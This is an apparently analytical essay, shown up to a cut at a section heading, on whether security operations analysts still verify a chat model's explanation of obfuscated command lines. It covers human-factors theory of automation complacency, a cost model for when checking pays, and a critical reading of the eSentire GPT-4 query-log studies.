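# Automation complacency in security operations: do analysts still check a language model's reading of a command line?

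## What an analyst does with an unfamiliar command line

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack and investigates alerts. Part of an analyst's work there is reading command lines, the logged text instructions that started programs. Many are nearly unreadable, and since about 2023 analysts have been pasting the difficult ones into chat models such as GPT-4 and asking what they do. Within seconds, the model returns a command reading, a plain-language account of the command that tends to be fluent whether or not it is right. Automation complacency means, roughly, checking an automated aid less often than its risk of error warrants. No known study has directly measured whether analysts grow complacent about command readings, and the question remains open.

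### The team and its alerts

Some SOCs protect the organisation they belong to, and others sell monitoring to outside customers. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from an American not-for-profit research company, says that there are thousands of SOCs and that no two are structured in exactly the same way. Most have tiers, and *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes four. Tier 1 analysts, who are often junior, do the triage, looking at each alert first and deciding whether it deserves more attention. Tier 2 investigates the alerts that tier 1 passes up, tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for intruders that no alert has revealed, and tier 4 manages the centre.

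Analysts described as "junior" can have very different amounts of experience. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) observed master's-level interns with about three months on the job. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 45 analysts at the monitoring company eSentire. All but three had three to five years of experience, and more than half of them still worked in tier 1.

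An alert with a command line attached usually begins with software on the monitored machine that records each program's name, command line and parent process (the program that launched it) as the program starts. The records go to a central log console, where detection rules compare them with suspicious patterns. One rule, Splunk's *Malicious PowerShell Process*, fires on encoded commands given to PowerShell, the command shell that administrators use to manage Windows machines. In its notes on the rule, Splunk tells users to expect false positives from legitimate scripts, administrators and applications. The alert therefore shows the analyst that a suspicious pattern occurred, but not whether anything is wrong.

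The analyst then either closes the alert as benign or escalates it to a higher tier. An unnecessary escalation takes up a senior analyst's time, and it can also interrupt business if the SOC acts on it. *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) points out that whoever receives the warning must be convinced that a response is worth that possible interruption, so an escalation needs evidence. But somebody does at least look at an escalated alert again. A closed alert normally gets no second look, so if it belonged to an attack, the attacker keeps working.

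The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described such a delay in a 2025 advisory. Intruders entered a large federal agency's network on 11 July 2024 through an unpatched public-facing server. Four days later, the agency's endpoint software detected a proxy tool they had brought with them and raised an alert, but nobody at the agency saw it. The SOC found the intrusion on 31 July, after the intruders had moved on to two more servers. Nobody misread a command in this case, but an analyst who closes an alert by mistake leaves the intruder just as free to continue.

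Analysts are inclined to close alerts because so few are linked to real attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large operational environment in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. An analyst who closed every alert there unread would be right about 99.99% of the time but would miss every attack. Real attacks were also too rare for the researchers in the 2025 field study to wait for a usable number, so they injected ten of their own by replaying attack traffic into the SOC's sensors.

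### Why a command can be hard to read

Here is a harmless command line of the kind that sets off such a rule:

`powershell.exe -NoProfile -EncodedCommand dwBoAG8AYQBtAGkA`

The first word starts PowerShell, and `-NoProfile` stops it from loading the user's profile, a script of personal settings. `-EncodedCommand` means that the next item is a command in Base64, which represents arbitrary data using only letters, digits and a few symbols. The last sixteen characters decode to `whoami`, the name of a small Windows program.

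The conversion uses no key or password, so anyone can reverse it. PowerShell requires the text to be in UTF-16LE, which stores each of these letters as two bytes, the second of them zero, so six letters make twelve bytes. Base64 then turns every three bytes into four characters, which gives sixteen characters. The zero bytes produce the capital As scattered through the string.

An obfuscated command is one written or encoded so that its effect is hard to see from its text. The example barely meets this definition, which applies whatever the motive. Encoding alone is little evidence of an attack, because it also has legitimate uses. Microsoft's official help page, *about PowerShell exe*, recommends the option for commands with complicated quotation marks or curly braces, which other programs tend to garble when passing them along. Malware authors encode their commands to avoid detection, according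 to *Investigating PowerShell Attacks* by Red Canary, a security company whose analysts see thousands of PowerShell command lines a day.

PowerShell also accepts shortened option names, so `-enc` or even `-e` works in place of `-EncodedCommand`, and a reader who has only seen the long form may not recognise the short one. Microsoft's help page lists seventeen options for starting PowerShell, not counting the one that displays help. Other programs have their own options, and the same letter can mean different things in different programs.

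Commands can also be nested, so that one program starts a second and passes it text that tells it to start a third. In a common case, cmd.exe, the older Windows command prompt, launches PowerShell with an encoded command. The analyst then has to work out which part of the line belongs to which program, and the decoded text may contain another encoded string. The work is simple but fiddly, and a tier 1 analyst has a queue of other alerts waiting.

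### Decoding, function and meaning here

Reading the example properly means answering three separate questions, and it pays to keep them apart because different evidence answers each.

*Decoding* means recovering the hidden text, which here is "whoami". There is exactly one right answer, and a free decoder produces it every time, so a language model's correct answer gives the analyst no extra information.

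*Function* is what the command does. According to Microsoft's reference page, whoami on its own displays the current account's domain and user name, such as "DOMAIN1\administrator", and further options list the account's groups and security privileges. The command changes nothing on the machine. Standard programs like this one are publicly documented, and chat models were presumably trained on many copies of that documentation. The function of a long script, or of a program that only one company uses, is harder to establish, and documentation may not exist.

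*Meaning here* is whether the command is to be expected on this machine, from this account, at this time. Suppose an administrator's installation script checks which account it is running under before it begins. It would produce the example command line every night on hundreds of machines, and an analyst would be right to close every resulting alert. If the parent process is a web server, however, there is rarely a legitimate reason for it to check its account. An intruder who has just broken in through a flaw in the server does have a reason, because the flaw determines which account the intruder controls, and the account determines what the intruder can do next.

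Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) describes how, in July 2025, a group it calls Storm-2603 broke into SharePoint servers, which companies use to share documents, and ran commands through w3wp.exe, the web server process behind SharePoint. One of the first was whoami, which the group ran to find out which account it had and with what privileges. The report also gives defenders a search query for another step of the attack, in which w3wp.exe leads to an encoded PowerShell command that plants a malicious file. The query needs both the parent process and the content of the command. It selects events by their parent process, automatically decodes the Base64 string, and then searches the decoded text for telltale file names.

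Practitioners disagree somewhat about whether the decoded content or the activity around it matters more. The pseudonymous blogger cyberwarrior76 argues in *Decoding the Chain* that what the decoded content does is decisive. The training company CyberDefenders, in its guide *Encoded PowerShell Detection*, also has analysts decode first, but warns them not to stop there because the parent process and network activity are often more conclusive. Which matters more probably depends on the command. If the decoded text downloads and runs an unknown program, the text alone may justify escalating. The text of a whoami command is the same whether its use is innocent or hostile, so an analyst can't tell which it is from the content.

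A chat model with no access to internal systems can only help decode a command line and explain what it does. Singh and colleagues explain that the GPT-4 eSentire's analysts used had no connection to the internet or to the SOC's own systems, and that company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. Such a model can still give conditional answers, for instance that whoami would be suspicious if it came from a web server, and it can take the parent process into account if the analyst pastes in the name. It cannot find out whether the installation script exists, or whether the administrator who supposedly ran it was on holiday. This is a limit of the set-up more than of language models as such, since some vendors now build assistants into the security console, where they can query the logs.

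The limit matters because a reading can be right about the first two questions and still mislead on the third. "This command displays the name of the current user and makes no changes to the system" is an accurate account of the example, but to an analyst with forty alerts waiting it also sounds like a reason to close the alert. If the parent process was w3wp.exe, the sentence is a wrongly benign reading (one that makes a malicious command look harmless), even though everything in it is true. An analyst who checked the decoding and the function would not find the problem.

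### How analysts managed before

Before chat models, an analyst who met the example would have looked it up. The help pages for PowerShell and whoami cover everything in it, but Microsoft's page on PowerShell's options shows only how to encode a command, not how to decode one. *PowerShell –EncodedCommand and Round-Trips*, a Microsoft blog post by a software tester, criticizes this omission and provides one line of code for decoding. Many analysts used CyberChef, a free tool for chaining simple conversions, which can decode this string in two steps. Some companies, including Red Canary, automated the decoding so that analysts could see the plain text.

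If that failed, analysts could turn to colleagues or written procedures. New analysts at the SOC in the 2025 field study practised on alerts while an experienced tier 2 analyst gave them continuous feedback. Most SOCs also keep playbooks, which set out the steps for a given type of alert. According to Kersten and colleagues' 2023 paper, however, playbooks go out of date or cover only generic cases, and analysts in many SOCs rely mainly on tacit knowledge to choose what to look at.

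Even without a language model, analysts often leave evidence unchecked. In the field study, Kersten and colleagues had five tier 1 analysts think aloud through 400 investigations, and recorded whether each piece of information came from the log console, an outside tool or memory. The analysts looked at the behaviour of the affected machine in 97% of investigations, but looked for evidence about the attack itself in only 58% and for related alerts in 48%. They often remarked that a certain alert was common, but only one of them ever ran a search to see how often it had fired before. The median investigation took four actions. Most of the alerts concerned network traffic, so the percentages don't apply directly to command lines, but the habit of closing a familiar-looking alert on one convincing cue does. In 24 investigations, the analysts took a "404", the web's code for a missing page, as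 proof that an attempted connection had failed. That inference is often sound, and it saves a lot of time.

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed twelve employees of a working SOC real alarms from their own systems. The participants judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could seldom give a correct justification. A chat model's reading might improve on that, since it at least includes an explanation that somebody could dispute.

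A chat model should therefore be compared with a mixture of lookups, habit and memory. Even so, the lookups had a useful side effect. An analyst who ran a decoder saw the hidden text herself, and one who opened a help page had to take the command apart to know what to search for. Neither source depended on anyone's interpretation of that particular command. A chat model decodes the command and explains its function in one paragraph, and analysts seem to like this, since about 31% of the queries that Singh and colleagues collected at eSentire concerned commands. Analysts could use the time saved to work out whether the command belongs on this machine, which the model cannot determine, or they could move on to the next alert. Do they still run the decoder, open the help page and check the parent process once a fluent answer is on the screen?

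## Misuse, disuse and complacency defined for command readings

An analyst who closes an alert without running the decoder may be careless, or she may have judged correctly that the decoder would add nothing. A count of skipped checks is the same in both cases, so the definition of "complacent" needs to separate them. Most existing definitions come from research on pilots and other people who supervise machines.

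In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. They defined automation as a machine carrying out a function that a person used to perform. A language model's reading of a command line fits this definition, since analysts used to interpret commands themselves. But the studies they reviewed, from aviation, manufacturing, ground transport and medicine, predate language models by decades, so they can supply categories and likely causes for command readings but no measurements of them.

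### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

*Use* is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. An analyst who pastes a 600-character nested command into a language model, and then reads a plain `whoami` unaided, has made two such decisions. Parasuraman and Riley say that trust, mental workload and risk influence use, but they warn that these factors interact and that people differ so much that use is difficult to predict.

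According to anonymous online notes on *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, operators tend to rely on automation when they trust it more than their own ability to do the job by hand. If that holds in a SOC, the analysts who rely most on command readings will be those who know the least PowerShell, and they are also the least likely to notice a wrong reading. The notes also mention two studies that found no relationship between people's attitudes to automation and their reliance on it, so an analyst's opinion of chat models may be a poor guide to whether she checks their readings.

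*Misuse* is relying on automation more than its reliability and the stakes justify. Suppose a command starts cmd.exe, which starts PowerShell with an encoded string. The model explains the first two steps correctly and then guesses, without decoding the string, that it belongs to a software updater. The analyst finds this plausible and closes the alert.

Parasuraman and Riley list three sets of factors in failures to monitor automation: workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and the salience of its state indicators, meaning how easily the operator can see what the automation is doing. The analyst's workload comes from the queue. Consistency makes monitoring failures more likely because an analyst has no reason to look harder at a model that has been right for weeks. A chat model probably does worst on salience. A cockpit display can show which mode the autopilot is in, but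 a chat window looks the same whether the model decoded the string or guessed its meaning from the surrounding words.

*Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped. According to Parasuraman and Riley, the common cause is false alarms, which often arise because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. In a SOC, an analyst might ask a model about a dozen legitimate installation scripts, get a warning about each, and stop asking. She might then spend twenty minutes decoding the next command by hand, or close the alert without reading the command.

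Because attacks are rare, even an accurate model can produce mostly false warnings. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement in which about 0.01% of daily alerts belonged to a true attack. If, for simplicity, every alert carried a command, a million alerts would contain 100 real ones. A model that recognised 99% of the malicious commands and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones would produce 99 correct warnings and 9,999 false ones. A flagged command would still be almost 100 times as likely as the average one to belong to an attack, so an analyst who ignored the warnings would lose useful help, even though the model could reasonably seem useless.

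Human factors researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on cockpit traffic alerts, cites 1985 work by Sorkin and Woods showing that a person and an alarm together may do better than the person alone only if false alarms are fairly rare. Unlike an alarm, a chat model has no numeric threshold for an engineer to set, although an instruction such as "flag anything suspicious" presumably has an effect similar to lowering one.

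Designers and managers commit *abuse* when they introduce automation without due regard for its effect on human performance, so that the operator is left with whatever the machine doesn't do. The online notes give one of Parasuraman and Riley's examples, in which a policy of refusing manual control in bad weather contributed to a collision between transit trains. The managers had in effect made the driver's decision in advance by requiring the automation to stay in control.

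A closure quota could do the same to an analyst. Suppose a SOC manager sees that command readings arrive in seconds and doubles the target from 60 alerts per eight-hour shift to 120, which leaves four minutes per alert. If a proper check takes five, the manager has made it impossible to check every reading properly, and wrong readings can go through even if no analyst is lazy or over-trusting. A designer can also commit abuse, for instance by building a console that shows the reading and hides the original command behind a click.

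Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse. The quota pushes analysts towards misuse. Disuse might follow if managers put a warning from the model on every alert, since analysts would soon learn to scroll past it. Someone who looked only at the analyst's behaviour would correctly identify it as misuse or disuse but attribute it to the wrong cause.

### Complacency and automation bias

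Complacency and automation bias are forms of misuse. Complacency is checking an aid less often than the risk warrants. Automation bias is letting an aid's advice replace one's own search for evidence. Researchers usually sort the resulting errors into omission errors (missing a problem because the aid did not flag it) and commission errors (acting on wrong advice).

Researchers studied complacency and automation bias separately for years. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, combines them in a single model built around attention. The review found that complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Tier 1 work meets that condition almost by definition. While the language model explains one command, the analyst has to handle the rest of the queue manually,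 and verifying the explanation leaves less time for that work.

Complacency concerns how often an analyst checks the model's readings, so it takes many readings to establish, whereas automation bias concerns how she reached a single decision. An analyst who opens the help page after every reading still shows the bias if she only skims for words that match the model's account and closes the page when she finds them. An analyst can also skip the help page and avoid the bias if she treats the reading as one clue and examines the parent process. Anyone who measures checking from screen recordings or browser histories can therefore tell that an analyst opened a help page, but not whether the page could have changed her mind.

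Omission and commission errors are harder to separate for prose than for alarms, because an engine alarm either sounds or stays silent. Suppose a command installs a legitimate remote-support tool and then adds a hidden administrator account, but the model describes only the installation. An analyst who therefore misses the account commits an omission error. But the description also reads as advice that the command is routine, and closing the alert on that advice is a commission error. For command readings, it is more useful to ask whether the model wrongly presented the command as benign, which covers both errors.

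### How often should the analyst have checked?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to calling operators complacent. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Their objection is partly about blame, and the quota example shows why that part has force. It is also about logic. Somebody responsible for several things cannot watch all of them all the time, so it is sensible to check a reliable device only occasionally. A failure between checks will then sometimes go unnoticed. We therefore can't judge an operator by a missed failure until we have worked out how often she should have checked.

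Missing an error in an unchecked reading does not by itself show complacency. If an analyst checks 10 of 100 readings and misses a wrong one among the other 90, she may have been complacent, or 10 may have been the right number to check and she was unlucky.

One reply is to accept the objection and calculate the right amount of monitoring. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation in which participants handled several tasks, one of them automated. The researchers calculated the most efficient way to divide attention and compared it with data from earlier experiments. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time. Complacency should have made their monitoring worse as they got used to the automation, so the researchers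 concluded that complacency, a standard interpretation of such data, did not explain the poor monitoring.

Another reply is to stop using the word "complacency". Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 conference paper Aerossurance summarises, found little scientific agreement on what complacency is and proposed speaking of risk perception and risk tolerance instead. In those terms, a person either did not see the risk or saw it and found it acceptable. Aerossurance likes the proposal and suspects that investigators sometimes use "complacency" as a convenient label. It also reports that British rail investigators, reviewing cases since 2005, listed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of track-worker accidents and incidents. That figure may reflect a real and widespread problem, or investigators may cite complacency when they have no better explanation.

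Innes-Jones's distinction is useful, but we still need a benchmark, because a tolerance for risk can only be too high compared with something. It seems better to keep the word "complacency" without implying blame. An analyst is complacent if she checks less often than the risk warrants, even if her manager is the reason. This definition still requires a standard for how often the risk warrants checking.

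### When a check pays

A short calculation can supply the benchmark. Let *q* be the chance that the reading is wrong in a way that changes the disposition, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *k* the cost of the check. Both *L* and *k* are in minutes of work. An analyst who does not check faces an expected loss of *q* × *L*. One who checks pays *k* for certain and still faces *q* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, from the errors that her check misses. The difference between the two is *q* × *d* × *L* − *k*, so a check pays when

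*q* × *d* × *L* > *k*

and the left-hand side is the longest time that the check is worth.

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a SOC. Suppose that one reading in fifty is wrong in a way that matters, that a check catches four such errors in five, and that a missed attack adds 2,400 minutes of cleanup, or forty hours of one person's work. Checking before closing the alert then saves about 38 minutes on average (0.02 × 0.8 × 2,400). If the check takes five minutes, the analyst should do it.

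Now suppose she will escalate the alert to a second reviewer, who will examine the command afresh. A mistake would waste about 30 minutes of the reviewer's time. The check would save an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 30 = 0.48 minutes, so she can skip it. The table shows variations, all with a five-minute check.

| Situation | *q* | *d* | *L* (minutes) | Check is worth (minutes) | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
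| Closing the alert | 0.02 | 0.8 | 2,400 | 38 | Yes |
| Closing, after one check found nothing | 0.004 | 0.8 | 2,400 | 7.8 | Yes |
| Closing, after two checks found nothing | 0.0008 | 0.8 | 2,400 | 1.6 | No |
| Closing, with a check that cannot catch the error | 0.02 | 0 | 2,400 | 0 | No |
| Closing, where 0.01% of alerts are attacks | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 2,400 | 0.2 | No |
| Escalating to a second reviewer | 0.02 | 0.8 | 30 | 0.5 | No |

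The overall rate of checking is therefore a poor measure of complacency. Imagine two analysts who each close 50 alerts and escalate 50. One checks the reading before every closure and never before an escalation. The other does the reverse. Both check half their readings, but the first is following the rule, while the second spends 250 minutes on checks worth 24 minutes in total and skips checks worth 1,920. Any study of complacency has to count closures and escalations separately, and a low rate of checking before escalations may be sound.

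The second analyst is also plausible. Colleagues see her escalations and may criticise them, so an analyst who worries about her reputation has a reason to check the readings where an error would do the least harm. Some of that effort is still worthwhile because a check can also supply the evidence that an escalation needs. The rule leaves out this benefit because it counts only the errors that a check catches.

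The rows for repeated checks show when to stop. After a check finds nothing, the chance that the reading is wrong falls from 0.02 to about 0.004, so the next check is worth less. This assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching the error. Two checks that look at the same thing are not independent, and asking the model again barely counts as a check because both answers come from the same source.

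*d* depends on the kind of error as well as the effort. For the `whoami` launched by a web server, a decoder and a help page both have a *d* of zero, but looking up the parent process might take thirty seconds and would probably catch the error.

The row with *q* at 0.0001 gives the weakest case for more checking. A reading can only be wrongly benign if the command is malicious, so *q* for a closure cannot exceed the share of malicious commands among those analysts ask about. If that share were only 0.01%, a check would be worth about twelve seconds even with a model that misread every malicious command. The first row's 2% makes sense only if the commands analysts paste into a chat model are malicious far more often than the average alert. They may well be, since an obfuscated command is more suspicious than a routine one, but nobody seems to know by how much.

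A large enough *L* can also justify the check. With *q* at 0.0001, a five-minute check breaks even when a missed attack causes a loss equal to 62,500 minutes of work, which is about 26 working weeks for one person, or a little over five for a team of five. A serious breach can cause a far larger loss, while an intrusion that another alert exposes the next morning causes a far smaller one. People who disagree about whether analysts check enough may be disagreeing about *L*, and to settle the matter a SOC should start by estimating the losses from its own past incidents. Tests of the models give some idea of how often readings are wrong, and a SOC can estimate *d* by planting errors.

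The low *L* for escalations also assumes that the second reviewer reads the command. A second review is worth much less if the reviewer reads only the model's paragraph. Suppose that a reading hides an attack, the analyst escalates the alert anyway and copies the reading into the ticket, and one time in five the reviewer accepts it and closes the alert. The average loss is then 30 + 0.2 × 2,400 = 510 minutes, and with the same *q* the first analyst's check is worth about eight minutes again.

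This rule halves the checking time for a model that errs half as often, whereas in the flight-simulation model the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. The two calculations cover different tasks, so they need not contradict each other, but they show that a benchmark depends on the penalties its maker assigns. Anyone who calls analysts complacent should state and defend the benchmark they are using.

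### Why an analyst might skip a check that pays

*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) traces bad choices between using automation and doing a task by hand to three kinds of error. One is a recognition error, in which the person does not realise that there is a choice. For example, a new analyst who has only worked with a chat model may not know that a free decoder exists.

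An appraisal error is a wrong estimate of what each option is worth, and closed alerts make it easy to commit. With *q* at 0.02, an analyst who checks nothing has a slightly better than even chance of getting through 34 readings without an error that matters. If an error does occur, she probably won't find out, because nobody reopens the alert, and the reading will feel like another success. Aerossurance reports that rail investigators described something similar near Doncaster in May 2015. A track crew had a near miss after walking back along a line without first having the trains stopped. They had walked back the same way earlier that day without incident and assumed it would be safe again. All of them afterwards agreed that complacency was a factor. In Innes-Jones's terms, they had misjudged the risk because an uneventful walk was much weaker evidence of safety than they supposed.

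In an action error, the person knows which option is better and takes the other one. An analyst might know that she should decode the string but close the alert without doing so because her shift ends in ten minutes. The category is harder to apply when there is a quota. Beck and colleagues define the error as knowingly choosing the option with the lowest expected outcome, and under a quota it matters whose outcome counts, because the analyst spends *k* out of her own four minutes while the organisation or its customer suffers *L*. Skipping the check can therefore be better for her and worse for them, and telling her to be more vigilant would not change that.

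### Where the framework fits badly

Much of the research behind these ideas concerns operators who monitor a continuous process, where complacency shows up as checking the gauges too rarely. A chat model produces output only when an analyst asks, so she is paying attention when the answer arrives and already knows that she does not understand the command. That might make her more careful than a pilot who has been watching a steady needle for an hour. It might equally make her less able to check the answer, because a pilot can usually read the gauge behind an alarm, whereas she asked for help because she could not read the command. Findings about tasks that compete for attention seem more likely to apply to her than findings about attention that drifts over a long watch, which may not apply at all.

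Reliability is also harder to define for a command reading than for an alarm. An engineer can say that an alarm detects 95% of engine faults, but a command reading contains several claims, and the model may get the decoding right, the function half right and the meaning on this particular machine wrong. Its accuracy presumably varies with the kind of command too, so an analyst who has seen it explain fifty simple commands correctly has learned little about how it will handle a heavily obfuscated one. A single value of *q* hides these differences. She would need a rough *q* for each kind of command, which is hard to estimate after three months on the job.

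Prose also differs from an alarm because it contains reasons. Explaining each option in a command gives the analyst names to look up, which lowers *k*, while a bare verdict of "benign" gives her nothing to start from. But reasons can also persuade, and a detailed explanation of the wrong thing may make her feel that she has already verified it. Parasuraman and Riley's factors are not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

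The rule also has a weakness, because it treats each reading as a separate decision. An analyst who decodes a string by hand sometimes catches an error, and she also gets better at reading commands. If she skips every check that isn't worth the effort today, she may be worse at the ones that matter next year, and *d* will have fallen without anyone intending it. A SOC with many junior analysts therefore has a reason to ask for somewhat more checking than the rule recommends.

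Some of the misfit disappears if the assistant is built into the security console and explains every command before anyone asks. The analyst then sees a steady stream of readings, most of them dull and correct, which puts her in a position much closer to that of the pilot monitoring gauges. When analysts paste commands into a chat window instead, each consultation leaves a written query, unlike a glance at a gauge, but any check of the reading usually happens in another window.

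## What ten months of logged queries show

eSentire kept its analysts' written queries. Their chats with GPT-4 passed through the company's own gateway, a program between the staff and the model that stored every question and answer. Singh and colleagues, six researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and one at eSentire, took the 3,122 queries that analysts sent between 18 May 2023 and 7 March 2024 and tried to work out what the analysts wanted from each one. The queries come from real work, which makes them valuable, but they record only what happened in the chat window.

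### The pilot and the coding

Using the model was optional. During an investigation, analysts could open a browser page, paste something in and ask about it. The model was GPT-4-0613, a version from June 2023, and it received only the text the analyst entered.

Three of the researchers labelled each query by its wording with the specifics removed (such as "what does [x] do"), its subject, and the task behind it. They practised on the same 20 queries, compared notes, and then separately labelled 310 more. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.90 for wording, 0.82 for subject and 0.79 for task. They then divided the remaining queries, about 900 each, and checked one another's work. After dropping 32 queries that GPT-4 could not answer meaningfully, they had 3,090 left.

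They also grouped successive queries on one topic into conversations, using a gap of 30 minutes as a rough guide, with a kappa of 0.75. These are good scores, but they measure agreement on what a query asks for. Two coders can agree that "explain this" asks for an explanation without knowing whether the analyst then opened a decoder to check the answer.

### What the analysts asked about

Questions about command lines were the largest category, with 950 queries, or 31%, followed by requests to write or polish text (22%) and questions about code and scripts (11%). Nearly nine in ten of the command-line queries asked only what a command did or meant. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) connect the 31% with the worries about over-reliance that practitioners raised in interviews.

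A second analysis of eSentire's logs appears to give a higher figure. In *Collaborative Intelligence*, Lochner and Keplinger (2025) report that about 40% of the queries involved understanding complex text strings. They sorted the queries with BERTopic, a program that groups messages with similar meanings and labels each group with its characteristic words, then merged the resulting 90 topics into six clusters. The largest, mostly requests to explain command lines, held 1,044 queries, which they give as 40.34%.

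That percentage is correct only if the total is 2,588, the sum of the six clusters, but the dataset had 3,787 queries. BERTopic normally leaves out messages that fit no topic, which probably explains the other 1,199. The cluster is about 28% of all the analysts' queries. Lochner and Keplinger then had GPT-4 itself list use cases and assign every query to one, and 29% were assigned to "command line operations". Both figures are close to Singh's 31%, although the clusters overlap and the GPT-4 labels have no agreement score.

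Does this count as a replication? Almost certainly not, because the two papers seem to describe the same analysts and largely the same queries.

| | Singh and colleagues | Lochner and Keplinger |
|---|---|---|
| Company | eSentire | eSentire |
| Users | 45 | 45 |
| Model | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4-0613 |
| Stated length | 10 months | 10 months |
| Stated dates | May 2023 to March 2024 | October 2023 to February 2024 |
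| Queries | 3,122 before exclusions | 3,787 |
| Share about commands | 31% | 28–29% of all queries |

Martin Lochner is also an author of both. The printed dates of October to February are probably wrong, because they span five months, not ten, and at the average of 14 queries a day that Lochner and Keplinger give, 3,787 queries would take about nine months. They say the company switched on the chat application in September 2023, which would rule out queries from May. But eSentire announced on 22 August 2023 that it had first built the gateway for internal use and had now launched it to all 650 employees. The September date may therefore refer to a wider release of something that a few analysts already had.

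The extra 665 queries remain unexplained. Still, the two methods seem to give about the same share of command questions in one company's traffic. This is some reason to trust the coding, but it isn't evidence about other SOCs. Ndichu and colleagues likewise describe the study by Singh's team as single-organisation work that has yet to be replicated.

### Did the analysts keep the decision?

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used GPT-4 to make sense of evidence while "preserving analyst decision authority". They base this mainly on how rarely analysts asked for a verdict. About 4% of all queries were of the type "is it malicious". Among command queries the figure was 3%, or roughly 28 queries from seven analysts. In CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a news release, one of the researchers describes GPT-4 as "leaving judgement calls to the human expert", and later papers repeat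 the point as a finding.

Most analysts never asked GPT-4 whether a command was malicious, although they could have if they wanted it to decide. That is decent evidence about what they asked for, but I don't think it shows what they did with the answers.

Suppose an analyst pastes in an encoded command and asks what it does. GPT-4's answer is that it installs a software update, and she closes the alert. She made the decision, so she kept her authority in the researchers' sense. But every fact behind her decision came from GPT-4's reading of the command. This is automation bias, even though it began with the kind of question the researchers count as a sign of independence.

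The replies weaken the inference further. The researchers found that GPT-4's answers to command questions often inferred the command's purpose and pointed out suspicious behaviour, as well as explaining its function. Many also covered risks and recommended next steps. One summed up a command as an attempt to log in as a particular user without a password. An analyst who asked only what a command did might receive an assessment anyway. Once she was used to such warnings, a reply without one would suggest to her that the command was safe. Although 3% of command queries requested a verdict, the share of replies that contained or implied one could be many times larger.

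Analysts also had reasons unrelated to checking to avoid asking for verdicts. GPT-4 could not look at the machine, and an analyst with several years' experience would know that a verdict without that context was worth little. According to Lochner and Keplinger, every user had signed a policy statement that the company could investigate and report on the logs, so some analysts may not have wanted their employer to find them asking a chatbot whether to escalate.

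The evidence doesn't show that analysts failed to check, either. Some may have been using GPT-4 to check their own reading of a command. Lochner and Keplinger print one real query, asking GPT-4 to explain a PowerShell command that runs `netsh advfirewall show allprofiles state`. The command shows whether the Windows firewall is on. They think the operator could probably have read it unaided and asked to save time. If so, she would have noticed a badly wrong reading at once, without opening another window. But a colleague who had never heard of netsh could have sent the same query, and the two queries would look identical in the log.

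The bigger gap is in the data about the model's replies. Singh and colleagues used the replies for context but did not code them systematically, partly because they were studying the analysts and partly because there was often no objective standard for a useful answer. They did not measure how accurate the replies were or what happened to the cases. We therefore have no estimate of *q*, the chance that a reading is wrong in a way that changes the disposition. Without *q*, we couldn't say how often these analysts should have checked the model's readings, even if we knew how often they did.

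### One question, then silence

About 41% of the queries (1,277 of 3,090) were one-offs, meaning that the analyst asked a single question and did not follow it up. The other 1,813 came from 532 conversations. The 41% figure understates how often analysts stopped after one question, because a long conversation contributes many queries and a one-off only one. If we count each conversation or one-off as a single occasion, 71% of the 1,809 occasions ended after one question. Of the conversations, 57% had just two queries, so only about 13% of all occasions reached a third.

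Some analysts who made a single query surely took the first answer and moved on. But an analyst who reads the answer and then spends ten minutes in the logs also leaves a single query, as does one who finds the answer useless and gives up. The figures also cover every kind of task, including those where a single query is no cause for concern, such as asking GPT-4 to fix the grammar in an email.

Longer conversations are no better evidence that analysts checked the model's answers. The most common two-query pattern, which made up 16% of all conversations, was one command question followed by another. The second question was sometimes about a related command and sometimes about another aspect of the same one. In the latter case, the analyst may have been testing an answer she doubted, but she was still relying on the same model for evidence.

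About 3% of conversations (some 16) moved from understanding a command to summarising it, probably for a report. These matter despite their small number because, if the model's reading was wrong and the summary went into a ticket, the next reviewer would have received the same mistake.

The published list of query types contains a few signs of checking. One analyst had evidently looked elsewhere and found nothing before writing, "I can't find any information to verify [x]". The researchers labelled one other query as fact checking. They put 38 queries, about 1% of the total, in a category for reactions to earlier answers, which includes analysts confirming or questioning what GPT-4 had told them.

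Analysts probably checked more often than this 1% suggests. An analyst who looks up a command and finds that the reading was right has no reason to tell the model, so the chat log mainly contains checks that found an error or raised a new question. Checks that confirmed the reading, presumably the majority, are missing.

### Rising use by a few people

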